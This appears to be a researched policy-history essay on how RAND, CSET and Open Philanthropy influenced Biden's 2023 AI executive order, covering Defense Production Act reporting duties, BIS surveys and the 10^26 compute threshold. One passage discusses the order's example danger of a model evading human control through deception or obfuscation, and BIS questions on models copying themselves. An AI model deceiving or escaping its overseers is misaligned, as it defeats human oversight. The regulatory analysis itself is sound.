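The speech shows that Matheny wanted effective altruists in government and had thought about how they could be useful there. But he gave it six years before the order, and many movements encourage their members to take government jobs. A plan to place people in government is also different from a plan for particular rules. The case for his personal influence on the order has to rest on what happened in 2023.

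Jeff Alstott is a more direct link between Matheny's organization, RAND, and the order's text. He had worked in the White House before joining RAND, and by September 2023 he was directing its Center for Technology and Security Policy. The White House was taking advice from someone who had recently worked there and knew what officials could use. A critic can see this as the 2017 plan being carried out. It is equally consistent with officials needing help quickly and calling someone they already trusted.

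### What RAND contributed

The main account of RAND's role is an article by Brendan Bordelon, who had a recording of a RAND meeting. Politico published it in mid-December 2023, about six weeks after the signing. Senator Cruz cited the article in the Senate Commerce Committee letter for the claim that Matheny had acknowledged, days before Biden signed the order, that RAND helped draft it. Cruz also wrote that the drafts Politico described came from RAND's senior information scientist and other staff. He did not name the scientist, but the description fits Alstott.

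An AI researcher, whom Politico did not name, gave the sharpest criticism. Liberty Nation, a conservative commentary site, quotes the researcher as saying that helping an administration draft and carry out its own priorities would be technical assistance. The researcher said RAND had instead been the "initial recommender" of key provisions, which made it an "influence operation".

RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, responded that RAND's job is to research important subjects and share the results with policymakers, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023). Cruz thought RAND was downplaying its work when it spoke of initial recommendations. However, that description supports part of the researcher's point, because an organization that makes the initial recommendation for a provision may well have proposed it. DailyAI also reports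 that RAND drafted "the final documents", which goes further than the other accounts and is probably a loose paraphrase.

RAND's 2025 statement that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order can be reconciled with the recording. A chief executive can know that his staff are helping the White House, and tell a meeting about it, without writing or editing any of the order himself. Nothing published so far contradicts the statement if "role" means contributing text. The statement is hard to accept if "role" is meant more broadly, since Matheny ran the organization, decided how to spend the gifts from Open Philanthropy and had recently worked in the same White House as some of the officials.

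RAND also told Fox News that its researchers were answering requests. It could still have been the "initial recommender" if officials asked what to do about dangerous models and RAND suggested reporting. If they had already settled on reporting and only wanted a definition of a powerful model, RAND supplied just a detail of the policy. None of the accounts gives the wording or dates of the requests, and RAND's drafts apparently remain unpublished.

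Reports of "substantial" drafts are harder to reconcile with RAND's preferred description, though officials often ask outside experts to write their advice as draft language because it saves them a step.

### Open Philanthropy's gifts and Anthropic's trust

Open Philanthropy's October gift to RAND was its second of 2023 for work on emerging technology. Matheny could spend both gifts as he chose. He put the first, $5.5 million in April, into a technology policy training program and a research fund, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*. The foundation said his work at IARPA, CSET and the White House had impressed it. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* lists the October gift of $10.5 million under potential risks from advanced AI, although part of it went to a center for research on China.

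The April gift matters more here because October's came when the order was almost finished. It arrived as Reed's meetings were getting under way, and the research fund was meant to produce information that policymakers needed about emerging technology and security. Such money could have paid for the hours RAND's staff spent on the order, but no published record shows that it did, and neither gift's stated purposes mention Alstott's center. The center received $6 million after July 2024, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center*.

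Published totals for Open Philanthropy's funding of RAND vary. Cruz gave $16 million, the sum of the two gifts, while The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* put the total at $25 million. Some of the difference may come from gifts for other purposes, such as the $14 million Open Philanthropy gave RAND for biosecurity work.

All these sums are small for RAND, which had nearly 2,000 employees and more than $350 million in annual revenue when ChinaTalk's *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future* appeared. The two gifts of 2023 come to less than 5 percent of one year's revenue. RAND as a whole didn't depend on Open Philanthropy and would have had little reason to risk its standing with federal clients to please the foundation. But $16 million could still be a large part of RAND's budget for AI policy, and because Matheny could spend it at his discretion, he could start work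 on a subject before any agency had commissioned it. CSET depended far more on the foundation than RAND did.

In September 2023 Matheny also became one of the five initial trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust, as described in the company's announcement, would choose a growing share of Anthropic's directors and, within four years, a majority. Its trustees are meant to balance shareholders' interests against the company's stated public purpose. Anthropic calls them "financially disinterested" and designed the trust to keep them from having a financial stake in the company, so Matheny did not stand to gain if the order helped its business. But he had a duty to help oversee a developer that the order would regulate, while his staff were advising the White House on the regulation.

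Matheny left the trust in December 2023 to preempt conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work, according to an Anthropic statement quoted in the LessWrong post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Politico's article appeared the same month, though Anthropic did not link it to his departure. Cruz was out of date when he wrote to Matheny nine months later that "you are one of five members" of the trust, but he was right about the overlap that matters, in September and October 2023.

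### The records released in 2026

Matheny hired Buchanan through the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, according to federal records that the Washington Examiner obtained under the Freedom of Information Act and reported on in April 2026. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets the government borrow specialists from universities and think tanks for hard-to-fill jobs, usually while they stay on their home institution's payroll. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed it at the end of each month.

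The reimbursement matters because much of the suspicion about such appointments concerns who pays. In 2024 Cruz wrote to federal agencies that AI fellows hired under this law might be shaping policy to benefit their organizations' funders. Public money paid for Buchanan's government work, whereas Open Philanthropy's money paid the salaries in the fellowships that Politico had reported on in October 2023.

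Buchanan's later career gives little support to the theory that he preferred not to offend Open Philanthropy because he was on leave and his old center depended on it. By late 2025 he was at Johns Hopkins University's School of Advanced International Studies, and he told ChinaTalk that he did some advising for Anthropic and other AI and cybersecurity companies. That work is a reason to read his recent accounts with some care, but there is no sign that anyone had offered it to him in 2023. Pirate Wires found in 2026 that most of Biden's top AI officials had taken jobs at universities and think tanks, and some had joined the industry.

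The records are also only indirectly connected to the order. They concern an appointment made while Matheny worked at the White House, which he left 16 months before Biden signed the order. But because Matheny had hired Buchanan, he was partly responsible for who was advising Reed in 2023, even if he never worked on the draft. The Washington Examiner's main example of Buchanan's influence was the chip controls, which Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep in 2025. That later support does not show that Anthropic had anything to do with creating them.

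### The charge of capture

In his letter of 13 September 2024, Cruz made what amounted to a charge of regulatory capture, in which a government body comes to serve the industry it should control. He argued that the order would discourage innovation and protect "powerful and established AI companies", and that RAND had personal and financial connections to them. He cited Matheny's seat on the Anthropic trust and Tasha McCauley, an adjunct scientist at RAND who had sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023. He wrongly called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of these companies, though its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, did hold a stake in Anthropic. Moskovitz moved that stake to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, according to the Washington Examiner.

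Much of the letter is instead about Cruz's belief that the administration wanted to use AI rules to control speech. He cited contracts under which RAND had studied misinformation for the Department of Homeland Security. The frontier-model provisions are poor support for this belief, since they did not regulate what a model could tell its users. The closest they came was the definition of red-teaming, which included looking for discriminatory outputs.

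The reporting duties fell on whoever trained the very largest models, which in 2023 meant firms like OpenAI and Anthropic. The complaint about large companies deserves more attention, since big firms can afford to comply with rules that would burden a small competitor. But a newcomer would have had to report only once it could afford to train on the same scale, when a report would have been a minor expense. The large companies might still have gained less directly, for instance if the order led to stricter rules later.

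Critics on the left also thought that Open Philanthropy had too much influence, but they complained more about ideas than profits. The Daily Beast described the order as heavily shaped by RAND and saw a pattern of effective altruists gaining positions in government. Its other main example was Paul Christiano, a safety researcher and former Anthropic trustee who joined the AI Safety Institute. Critics cited by DailyAI said that focusing on catastrophes that may never happen draws attention away from racial bias and copyright infringement, and that this suits the companies responsible for those harms. DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND's influence on AI safety body* (2023) reported that the House science committee wrote to NIST in December 2023 with concerns about how research from groups like RAND might affect its work under the order.

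Most of the order deals with concerns other than catastrophic risk, which suggests that catastrophic risk did not displace them. The critics have a better case on legal force, because the order's most demanding duties for private companies are in the frontier-model provisions. On Washington AI Network, Buchanan attributed this to the limits of the president's authority. The president could use the Defense Production Act for those duties, but would have needed Congress to make companies disclose their training data to the public or label AI-generated content. The imbalance may therefore owe as much to the statutes available to White House lawyers as to RAND's priorities.

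The criticism continued after the order was revoked. In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, attacked what he called a "doomer industrial complex". A defender of effective altruism told Roytburg (2025), who covered the dispute for Fortune, that the world faces serious nuclear and biological risks and isn't prepared for advanced AI, and that the movement simply wants to do more about these problems. This is a reasonable defense of the movement's concern about these risks, but it doesn't address the complaint that one group of donors had unusual access to the people writing the rules.

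RAND's reply that it was doing its ordinary work is stronger on this point. The government has asked RAND for analysis since soon after the Second World War, and officials who sought its help in 2023 were following a normal routine. That makes the help look proper, but help given in response to a routine request can still decide the most important part of an order.

Donors often support people who already agree with them, as the Washington Examiner acknowledged in its own investigation, so shared views are also not evidence that the money created them. Buchanan's case is hard to judge. He became convinced of the importance of computing power around the time Open Philanthropy began funding CSET, but the research he cites as decisive was public, and anyone in his field could have drawn the same conclusion from it.

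Even if Open Philanthropy changed nobody's mind, it may have affected who was available to advise the White House. Its grants let people with a particular set of concerns study AI policy full time, years before most of Washington was interested. As a result, CSET and RAND had more specialists when Reed's office needed them in 2023 than they would have had otherwise. How much difference this made depends on who else the White House could have called. Other organizations also had technical staff, but fewer of those staff had spent years thinking about how to regulate large models.

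Cruz asked RAND to explain in detail its role in drafting the order, the first of five questions listed in the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship* (2024). He also asked for the names of everyone at RAND who had worked on the order or advised the government about it before publication, and set a deadline of 27 September 2024. The answers would have narrowed the dispute, but as the committee's senior Republican, then in the minority, Cruz could not compel them on his own. RAND appears not to have published any. Its short statement to Fox News a year later named no one who had worked on the order and did not mention the drafts.

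## Reporting by model developers under the Defense Production Act

Section 4.2(a)(i) of the order required the Commerce Department to make developers of dual-use foundation models report on their training activities (clause A), their model weights (clause B) and the results of their red-teaming (clause C). In the voluntary commitments of July 2023, the main companies had promised to protect their unreleased weights, but they had made no promise to tell the government how, and none about their training plans. Clauses (A) and (B) made reporting on both subjects compulsory under the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to organize military production.

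### What developers had to report

The order published by the White House applied these duties to companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop potential dual-use foundation models". Because of the word "potential", a company couldn't avoid reporting by arguing that nobody had yet shown its model to be dangerous. The word "intent" extended the duties to companies that had not started training. The drafters did not explain how a company demonstrates intent, though a large purchase of chips or a public announcement might have counted. In practice, companies could use training compute as a guide, with a default threshold of 10^26 operations. Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) named OpenAI, Microsoft and Google as companies that would have to report on large future models.

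Clause (A) required information about "any ongoing or planned activities related to training, developing, or producing" these models. The word "planned" is important because a government that hears of a training run in advance has time to prepare tests and ask about security, instead of only reacting once the developer releases the model.

The rest of clause (A) concerned the physical and cybersecurity protections that companies used to assure "the integrity of that training process against sophisticated threats". In computer security, integrity means that nobody has altered a system or its data without permission. An intruder who added documents to the training data or changed the training code might give the finished model a hidden flaw that its developer would struggle to find. "Sophisticated threats" usually means well-funded hackers, especially those working for foreign governments.

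Clause (B) covered the "ownership and possession" of model weights and how companies protected them. The owner and the possessor can be different organizations, for instance when a developer owns the weights and a cloud company stores them in its data center. Each extra copy gives thieves another target, so officials would need to know about both to judge how exposed a model was.

Neither clause set a standard. A company with poorly protected weights would have complied by describing its protections accurately. RAND wanted the government to make security mandatory, but the order did not do so. Officials could have used the companies' reports to warn a company about a hacking campaign, press it privately for better defenses or design later rules. But Section 4.2 did not let them halt a training run because of what a company reported.

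### Section 705 and the industrial-base surveys

President Truman signed the Defense Production Act (DPA) during the Korean War. Congress later let several of its original titles expire, including those with powers to settle labor disputes and control consumer loans, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Three titles remain. Under Title I, the president can make a company fill the government's orders before those of other customers. Title III provides loans, subsidies and other help for expanding production. Title VII includes miscellaneous powers, among them the power to demand information under section 705.

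Section 705 gives the president very broad power to require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony from any person, as "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" for carrying out the Act. Congress specified that this includes gathering information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. The president may obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", so an agency can require answers to its questions without first writing a regulation.

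The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also administers the controls on chip exports to China, held the DPA's information-gathering power long before 2023. President Obama's Executive Order 13603 of March 2012, which Covington's *Adjusting Certain Delegations* (2026) describes as the government's operating manual for the Act, assigned DPA powers to the departments, and Commerce passed the information-gathering power to BIS.

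The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses section 705 for industrial-base surveys. It sends companies in an industry a letter and a questionnaire with a deadline. Its posted survey rules require a company to answer completely, even if it has signed a nondisclosure agreement with a customer or supplier. If a company refuses, BIS can issue a subpoena and the government can ask a federal court to enforce it. Willful refusal is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a company that can train a frontier model, so the court order and the threat of prosecution matter more.

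Under the rules, BIS treats every answer as confidential and may disclose one only if the under secretary in charge decides that withholding it would be contrary to the interest of the national defense. An official who willfully breaks this rule faces the same penalties as a company that willfully refuses to answer.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had run such surveys for the Defense Department, the armed services, NASA and other agencies. They usually ask about employment, suppliers, finances, production and research, sometimes with a few extra questions for a particular industry. After a December 2023 report to Congress on the chip industry, BIS used section 705 to survey how far critical American industries relied on older types of chips from Chinese manufacturers. A compulsory questionnaire about a sensitive technology was therefore fairly routine work for the office given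 the AI assignment.

The Defense Production Act appealed to a White House that wanted binding rules in 2023, because Congress was unlikely to supply a new power soon. *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra 2025), a policy brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, counts more than 120 AI bills in Congress, of which only a handful became law, mostly inside larger packages that promoted research. Section 705 of the Act already applied to any company and protected trade secrets, and an existing office had experience using it. BIS also had a standing approval for its surveys under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which requires agencies to get clearance before sending questionnaires to the public, and it planned to use the same approval for AI reports.

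The alternatives to the Defense Production Act were worse. The drafters used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act for the provisions on foreign customers of cloud companies. That law deals with foreign threats and foreign transactions, so it would have been a poor basis for questioning an American company about a model it was training for itself in an American data center.

### The objection that disclosure is not production

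The order's use of the DPA drew attacks before the first reports were due. In late January 2024 the technology lobby, Republican lawmakers and conservative activists were trying to undo the reporting requirement, according to a Politico report carried in AllSides' *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024). The administration replied that the threat AI posed to national security justified using the Act. In March, Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, told a House hearing that the order would let the government surveil a whole industry for risks that had nothing to do with production, as The Washington Times (2024) reported. The law firm Morrison Foerster had asked in *The AI Executive Order* whether the compelled disclosures fell within the authority Congress had granted.

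Mehra makes the fullest case that the reporting requirements did not fall within the Act. Section 705 gives the president discretion, but only for enforcing or administering the rest of the Act, whose purpose is to make sure that the country can get the goods and services it needs for national defense. Presidents have mostly used the Act to deal with tangible shortages in real crises. Ford used it to speed construction of the Trans-Alaska Pipeline, Carter to fund synthetic fuels, and Trump to obtain ventilators and masks during the pandemic. AI was not in short supply in 2023. On this view, the government wanted the reports so that it could regulate AI later, rather than to secure supplies.

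She adds that a judge could apply the test from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*. In that case, a federal appeals court reviewed an order that President Clinton had based on a procurement law, and it wanted a close connection, or "nexus", between the order and the law's purposes. She says a judge might also invoke the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress before making decisions of great economic or political significance.

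The government's reply starts from the Act's definitions. "National defense" includes homeland security and, since the George W. Bush administration, the protection of critical infrastructure, which can be "cyber-based". The order's stated aim in Section 4.2(a) was to ensure the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defense and critical infrastructure. The phrase "continuous availability" is awkward in a passage about safety testing and makes more sense as a lawyer's attempt to connect the reports to the Act's concern with supply.

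BIS argued in its proposed rule, published in the Federal Register on 11 September 2024, that defense manufacturers already used AI to improve aircraft, signals intelligence and cyber defense, and would need dual-use foundation models to keep up with foreign competitors. It said the government therefore had to know how many companies were building such models, whether the models were reliable enough for uses in which an error could kill someone, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them.

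That is a reasonable account of why the military would care about clauses (A) and (B). A shortage need not already exist, because Congress authorized studies of what industry is capable of, and the government would have little reason to run them only after a crisis began. But BIS also wanted to know whether a model could help a terrorist make a biological weapon or copy itself to other computers. It justified those questions by saying that the defense industry had to prepare for hostile use of AI, which is less closely connected to production. The questions about training security and weights therefore had a stronger legal basis than those about dangerous abilities.

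Mehra's brief is weaker on what the order required. She says Section 4.2 rested on vague concerns about ethics, transparency and bias, but the passages she quotes come from the order's opening statement of purpose and its general principles. She also thinks a court would probably uphold an order from President Trump that made AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. This nearly concedes the security half of clauses (A) and (B), as long as the president gives the right reasons. The major questions argument also looks doubtful given the Federal Register notice, in which BIS estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year across all the companies, or about two and a half full-time jobs.

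By 2023, presidents of both parties had stretched the Act much further than requiring companies to answer a questionnaire would. Mehra thinks both Trump and Biden exceeded it, Trump when he ordered meat plants to stay open and Biden when he intervened in a baby formula shortage. Biden also used it for clean energy, and Trump has since used it to increase mineral and energy production, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* treats the AI reports as one of several new uses that should make Congress consider reforms before renewing the Act. Such broad use is a good argument for amending the law. It also helps explain why White House lawyers, working under the law as it stood, would have thought the risk acceptable.

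No court appears to have ruled on the question before the order was revoked, but the order still mattered as a precedent afterward. When Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in February 2026, Lawfare judged that he probably meant Title I, which contains the Act's main power to compel companies. Biden had used only the power to collect information under Title VII. Even so, Biden's order made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all, though a court would still have to consider whether each demand was lawful.

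### The survey of January 2024

The order gave Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to impose the reporting requirements. BIS issued a mandatory survey on 26 January, according to the Federal Register. It went to companies BIS had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models.

Public statements from that week do not quite match this date. Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), published on the day BIS issued the survey, reported Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo as saying that the administration was preparing to use the Act. By 29 January the White House was listing the use of DPA powers among its completed actions, as Norman-Diamond (2024) reported for Fox News. The administration had sent out the questions by then, but companies still had to answer them.

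By the time of the September proposal, Commerce had collected initial responses from major AI developers and providers of computing power, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. BIS has not published the respondents' names or answers, and the confidentiality rules would normally prevent it.

In its September notice, BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and computing clusters, and it noted that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the compute threshold. The early reports must therefore have dealt largely with plans. If the drafters had limited clause (A) to models that companies had already trained, Commerce might have had almost nothing to collect on training in the order's first year.

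### The proposed rule of September 2024

The survey collected information once, but the order required it "on an ongoing basis". BIS therefore proposed a permanent regulation and took public comments until 11 October 2024. The table shows how the regulation would have changed model developers' duties.

| | The order | The proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, potential dual-use foundation models | Any US person or organization that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, or plans to within six months |
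| How often | On an ongoing basis | Every quarter |
| Subjects | Training, weights and red-team results | The same three, plus other information on safety, reliability and national security |
| Time to answer | Not specified | 30 days after receiving BIS's questions |

Reporting would have had two stages. On 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, a company would email BIS to say whether it had carried out a training run above the threshold or planned one in the next six months. BIS would then send detailed questions. The company would have 14 days to correct incomplete answers and seven days to respond to any request for clarification. Once a company had notified BIS of a large run, it would have to confirm each quarter that it had nothing new to report, until it had done so seven times in a row.

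The six-month window gave "intent" a practical meaning. A company that planned a run at least three months ahead would always have to notify BIS before starting. But one that decided on a run in May and began it in June could wait until 15 July, when training might be well under way, and the detailed answers would come later still. The reports would have given officials a fairly good picture of the industry's plans, but a poor means of stopping anything urgent.

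BIS also went beyond the order. Its notice attributes four reporting subjects to Section 4.2(a)(i), but the order has only three. The fourth is "other information" about the safety and reliability of these models, or about activities or risks that raise national security concerns. The attribution may be a mistake, since the same notice soon refers to "obligations 1–3". But BIS also put the fourth subject into the text of the regulation, and specified that its questions might not be limited to the listed topics. The broadest question in the scheme therefore came from the agency carrying it out, ten months after RAND's work on the order had ended.

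BIS described the uses of the answers mostly in terms of helping the defense industry. Officials would use them to decide whether to encourage the development of certain models, which models were secure enough for military products, and whether the country should invest in countering dangerous abilities. They also wanted to ensure that "adequate safeguards" were in place against theft and misuse. The proposal did not include a way to order a company to add safeguards, but if the government had found a company's safeguards inadequate, it would probably have looked for one.

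The public comments included objections from opposing sides. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), written for the Center for Data Innovation, criticized the use of compute thresholds to decide who must report. The think tank IAPS, in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, recommended a voluntary channel through which company employees and third parties could also submit information to BIS.

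The IAPS comment identified a real weakness in the proposal. BIS would have depended on each company's description of its own security, and a company can wrongly believe its weights are secure. Section 705 allows inspections of premises, but BIS proposed no routine ones.

### What remained after the revocation

BIS had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, just over three months after the comment period closed. Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) reported that the revocation immediately halted the requirements for developers, and IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order* listed proposed rulemaking among the work that stopped that day. Davis Polk's *Trump administration signals support for domestic AI development* explains that another Trump order told agencies to find actions taken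 under the Biden order that might obstruct the new administration's policy, and to suspend, revise or rescind them where appropriate.

Even so, Commerce's spring 2025 agenda of planned regulations still listed the reporting rule at the final-rule stage, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). This is weak evidence that the new administration wanted the rule, because agencies often carry old entries forward and this one cited the revoked order as part of its legal authority.

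Commerce could have justified a similar rule without the Biden order, because section 705 and Obama's 2012 delegation were still in place. Trump had withdrawn only an instruction to use the power. The power is temporary, though, and Congress has renewed the Act at least 53 times since 1950. Taxpayers for Common Sense records a lapse in October and November 2025. In December 2025, Congress extended the Act to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

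The government does not seem to have explained publicly what it did with the answers it had already collected. They are confidential under section 705, so the revocation did not allow anyone to publish them. It is therefore hard to know whether officials learned anything about weight security from the reports that they couldn't have learned by asking the companies informally.

### Who chose the law and who chose the questions

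It isn't clear who first suggested using the DPA to make AI developers report. CSET, where Jason Matheny and Ben Buchanan had worked, is a plausible source. CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century* covers Obama's delegation order and Title VII, which contains section 705, so people from CSET were likely to know about the power. But describing the Act's tools is different from proposing that companies report their training runs. The Senate testimony of RAND's Jeff Alstott in September 2023 came too late to show who suggested it first, because officials had been preparing executive orders since at least June.

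Even if RAND or CSET did suggest the Act first, the White House would probably have used it without them. Its lawyers had few other ways to compel information from American companies without a new statute. The administration had already invoked the Act for vaccines, baby formula and clean energy, and Commerce had an office that routinely sent out section 705 questionnaires. Different advisers might have sped up the lawyers' search, but they probably would not have changed its result unless they had persuaded the White House to settle for voluntary reports.

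The questions are harder to explain by the government's ordinary practice. BIS surveys typically cover staff, suppliers and finances, and BIS would ordinarily have no reason to ask who possesses a set of model weights. Someone who understood frontier AI must have supplied that question, and Buchanan, with his background in AI and cybersecurity, was one official who could have done so without RAND's help.

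The case for RAND's importance is weakest on weight security. The companies had publicly promised in July to guard their weights, so asking how they were doing it was an obvious next step. The national security staff also had their own reason to ask, because their controls on chip exports to China would achieve much less if Chinese hackers could copy the models that American companies trained on the same chips. An official could reach that conclusion without any view on whether AI might escape human control. RAND's staff may have improved the wording, for example by separating possession from ownership, but the order would very likely have covered weight security without them.

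The AI safety community as a whole may deserve more credit if safety researchers inside the companies helped put weight security into the July commitments, because that influence would have reached the drafters whether or not anyone contacted RAND.

Advance notice of training has no such precedent in the July commitments or the chip controls. BIS surveys do ask about research and development, and a defense planner might like to know what models are coming, but neither is an obvious reason for a continuing duty to report training plans. The duty fits better with a concern that a model could be dangerous before its release because someone might steal it or its developers might lose control of it. That concern was common in the AI safety community in 2023 and much less common elsewhere in Washington. Without advisers who shared it, the White House might well have asked companies to report only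 after finishing a model.

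## The 10^26 threshold and the definition of a dual-use foundation model

The reporting duties applied to companies developing potential dual-use foundation models, but Section 3(k), which defines the term, gives no figure for training compute. The definition depends largely on what a model can do, which a company can't test before training the model, so a company planning a training run could not tell from the definition whether it had to report.

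Section 4.2(b) set default thresholds that applied until the Commerce Department defined its own. The general threshold was 10^26 operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA and protein sequences, it was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

### Two definitions of one term

LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes the order as having "two complementary definitions". Section 3(k) describes the danger, and the default compute threshold gives a measurable sign that the danger might be present. They cover different models, however. A harmless model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would have crossed the threshold, while a smaller model that could help someone design a pathogen might have met every part of 3(k) without crossing it.

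The 10^23 threshold for biological models fits the definition worst. A model trained mainly on protein sequences has narrow data and a narrow purpose, and it can be much smaller than section 3(k) requires. The White House text applied the threshold to "any model" trained this way but placed the duty to report on developers of potential dual-use foundation models, so a biotechnology company could have argued that it had nothing to report. The drafters may have added the threshold without revising the definition.

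They had good reason to want a lower figure, because specialized models can be dangerous with little compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, gives the example of MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool. When its users had it search for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic, it found tens of thousands in under six hours, including known biochemical agents. But MegaSyn designs chemicals, so a threshold for biological sequences would not have covered it. The order also didn't define "primarily", and the article points out that it is hard to verify how much of a model's training data is biological, or to say how much should count when a developer mixes it with other data.

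The order's thresholds count both floating-point operations, which use numbers that can have fractional parts, and integer operations, which use whole numbers. AI training mostly uses floating-point operations, but Heim (2024) noted in *Training Compute Thresholds* that this could change. The drafters counted both so that a developer couldn't avoid reporting by switching from one to the other.

The order did not say which stages of training count toward the threshold. Published estimates of training compute usually cover only the final run of pretraining, in which a model learns from its main body of data. Developers then improve the model with fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, and they may use other models to generate some of the data. The European Union's AI Act counts all of this toward its own threshold. Under Biden's order, a company near the threshold could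 have chosen to count only the final pretraining run.

### The example dangers in 3(k)

The first half of 3(k) comes from computer science. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023), Anderljung and colleagues quote an earlier academic report that defined foundation models as "trained on broad data" and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The order uses much the same language. Anderljung and colleagues warned that these concepts might be too vague for a regulation and suggested that a regulator could instead list particular model designs or abilities. The order's drafters kept the broad wording and added the minimum number of parameters.

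The second half of the definition lists three example dangers: "lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to weapons of mass destruction, "enabling powerful offensive cyber operations", and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

The third example is the clearest sign in 3(k) of the AI safety community's influence. In the first two, a person uses a model to do harm, and officials had worried about terrorists with pathogens and hackers with better tools long before ChatGPT. In the third, the danger comes from the model itself, which might mislead the people in charge of it or hide what it is doing. Safety researchers had been writing about this possibility for years, but in 2023 it was still unusual for an American president to put it in a legal definition.

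The clause on deception had little legal effect. The list begins with "such as by", so the examples did not limit the definition, and a model that could help make weapons would have met it without the clause. In addition, as long as Commerce used the default thresholds, the duty to report depended on the number of operations, not on which danger a model posed. The clause mattered more as a statement of what the government should look for when it wrote testing guidelines.

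### What 10^26 operations means in practice

The 10^26 threshold refers to the total number of operations used to train a model. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* mistakenly described it as a number of calculations per second. OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-4, but an outside estimate is about 2.1 × 10^25 operations. The order's threshold is nearly five times that.

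Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* that a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $104 million. He assumed that a company would use Nvidia's H100 chips and do its calculations with 8-bit numbers, a compact format that some developers had adopted. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 such operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so he assumed 40 percent of that speed, or 2.88 × 10^18 operations an hour. At that rate, the run would take about 34.7 million chip-hours, which would cost $69 million at $2 an hour. He then added 50 percent for bugs and failed runs.

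On these assumptions, a company with 10,000 H100s would need almost five months to reach the threshold. An H100 works at about half the speed with 16-bit numbers, which would double the cost. Clark also calculated a cost of $119 million, before allowing for failures, for Nvidia's older A100 chips, assuming 16-bit numbers, 60 percent efficiency and a price of 80 cents an hour. *Frontier AI Regulation* had put the cost of the computing alone at nearly $100 million or more.

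In 2023 the general threshold of 10^26 operations applied to companies that could spend roughly $100 million on a single model, and very few had done so. Under Clark's assumptions for the H100, reaching the biological threshold of 10^23 operations would take about 35,000 chip-hours and cost around $69,000, which a university laboratory could afford. Heim considers it an advantage of compute thresholds that they spare academics and small firms, but only the general threshold did so.

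### Where the number came from

Jeff Alstott's Senate testimony, which Senator Cruz compared with the order, came 41 days before the signing. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) proposed the same threshold as the order, 10^26 operations, which he described as "several times larger than any AI system made before". But he attached it to a different duty, which would have required companies above the threshold to protect their models from theft and leaks. He did not ask them to report their training runs.

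An earlier proposal from RAND is much closer to the order. On 22 June, 130 days before the signing, Jason Matheny told the House science committee that the government should require companies to report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models. *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny 2023) gave 1,000 AI chips, 10^26 operations and 100 billion parameters as example thresholds. The order required reports on clusters, on training and on who held the weights of trained models. It set a lower minimum for parameters and moved it into the definition of a dual-use foundation model, but the structure is the same. Matheny's proposal appears to be the first public one to make 10^26 operations the trigger for reports to the US government. Alstott noted that his testimony built on Matheny's.

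Matheny had made nearly the same proposal on 19 April to a subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee. He also said, in *Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny 2023), that the Defense Department could use the Defense Production Act to require the reports. RAND's president had therefore publicly recommended the statute, the subjects of the reports and example thresholds about two months before officials told reporters they were preparing executive orders. This is stronger evidence of influence than the testimony Cruz relied on. It also makes it more likely that the idea of using the Act to require advance notice of training came from RAND or people close to it.

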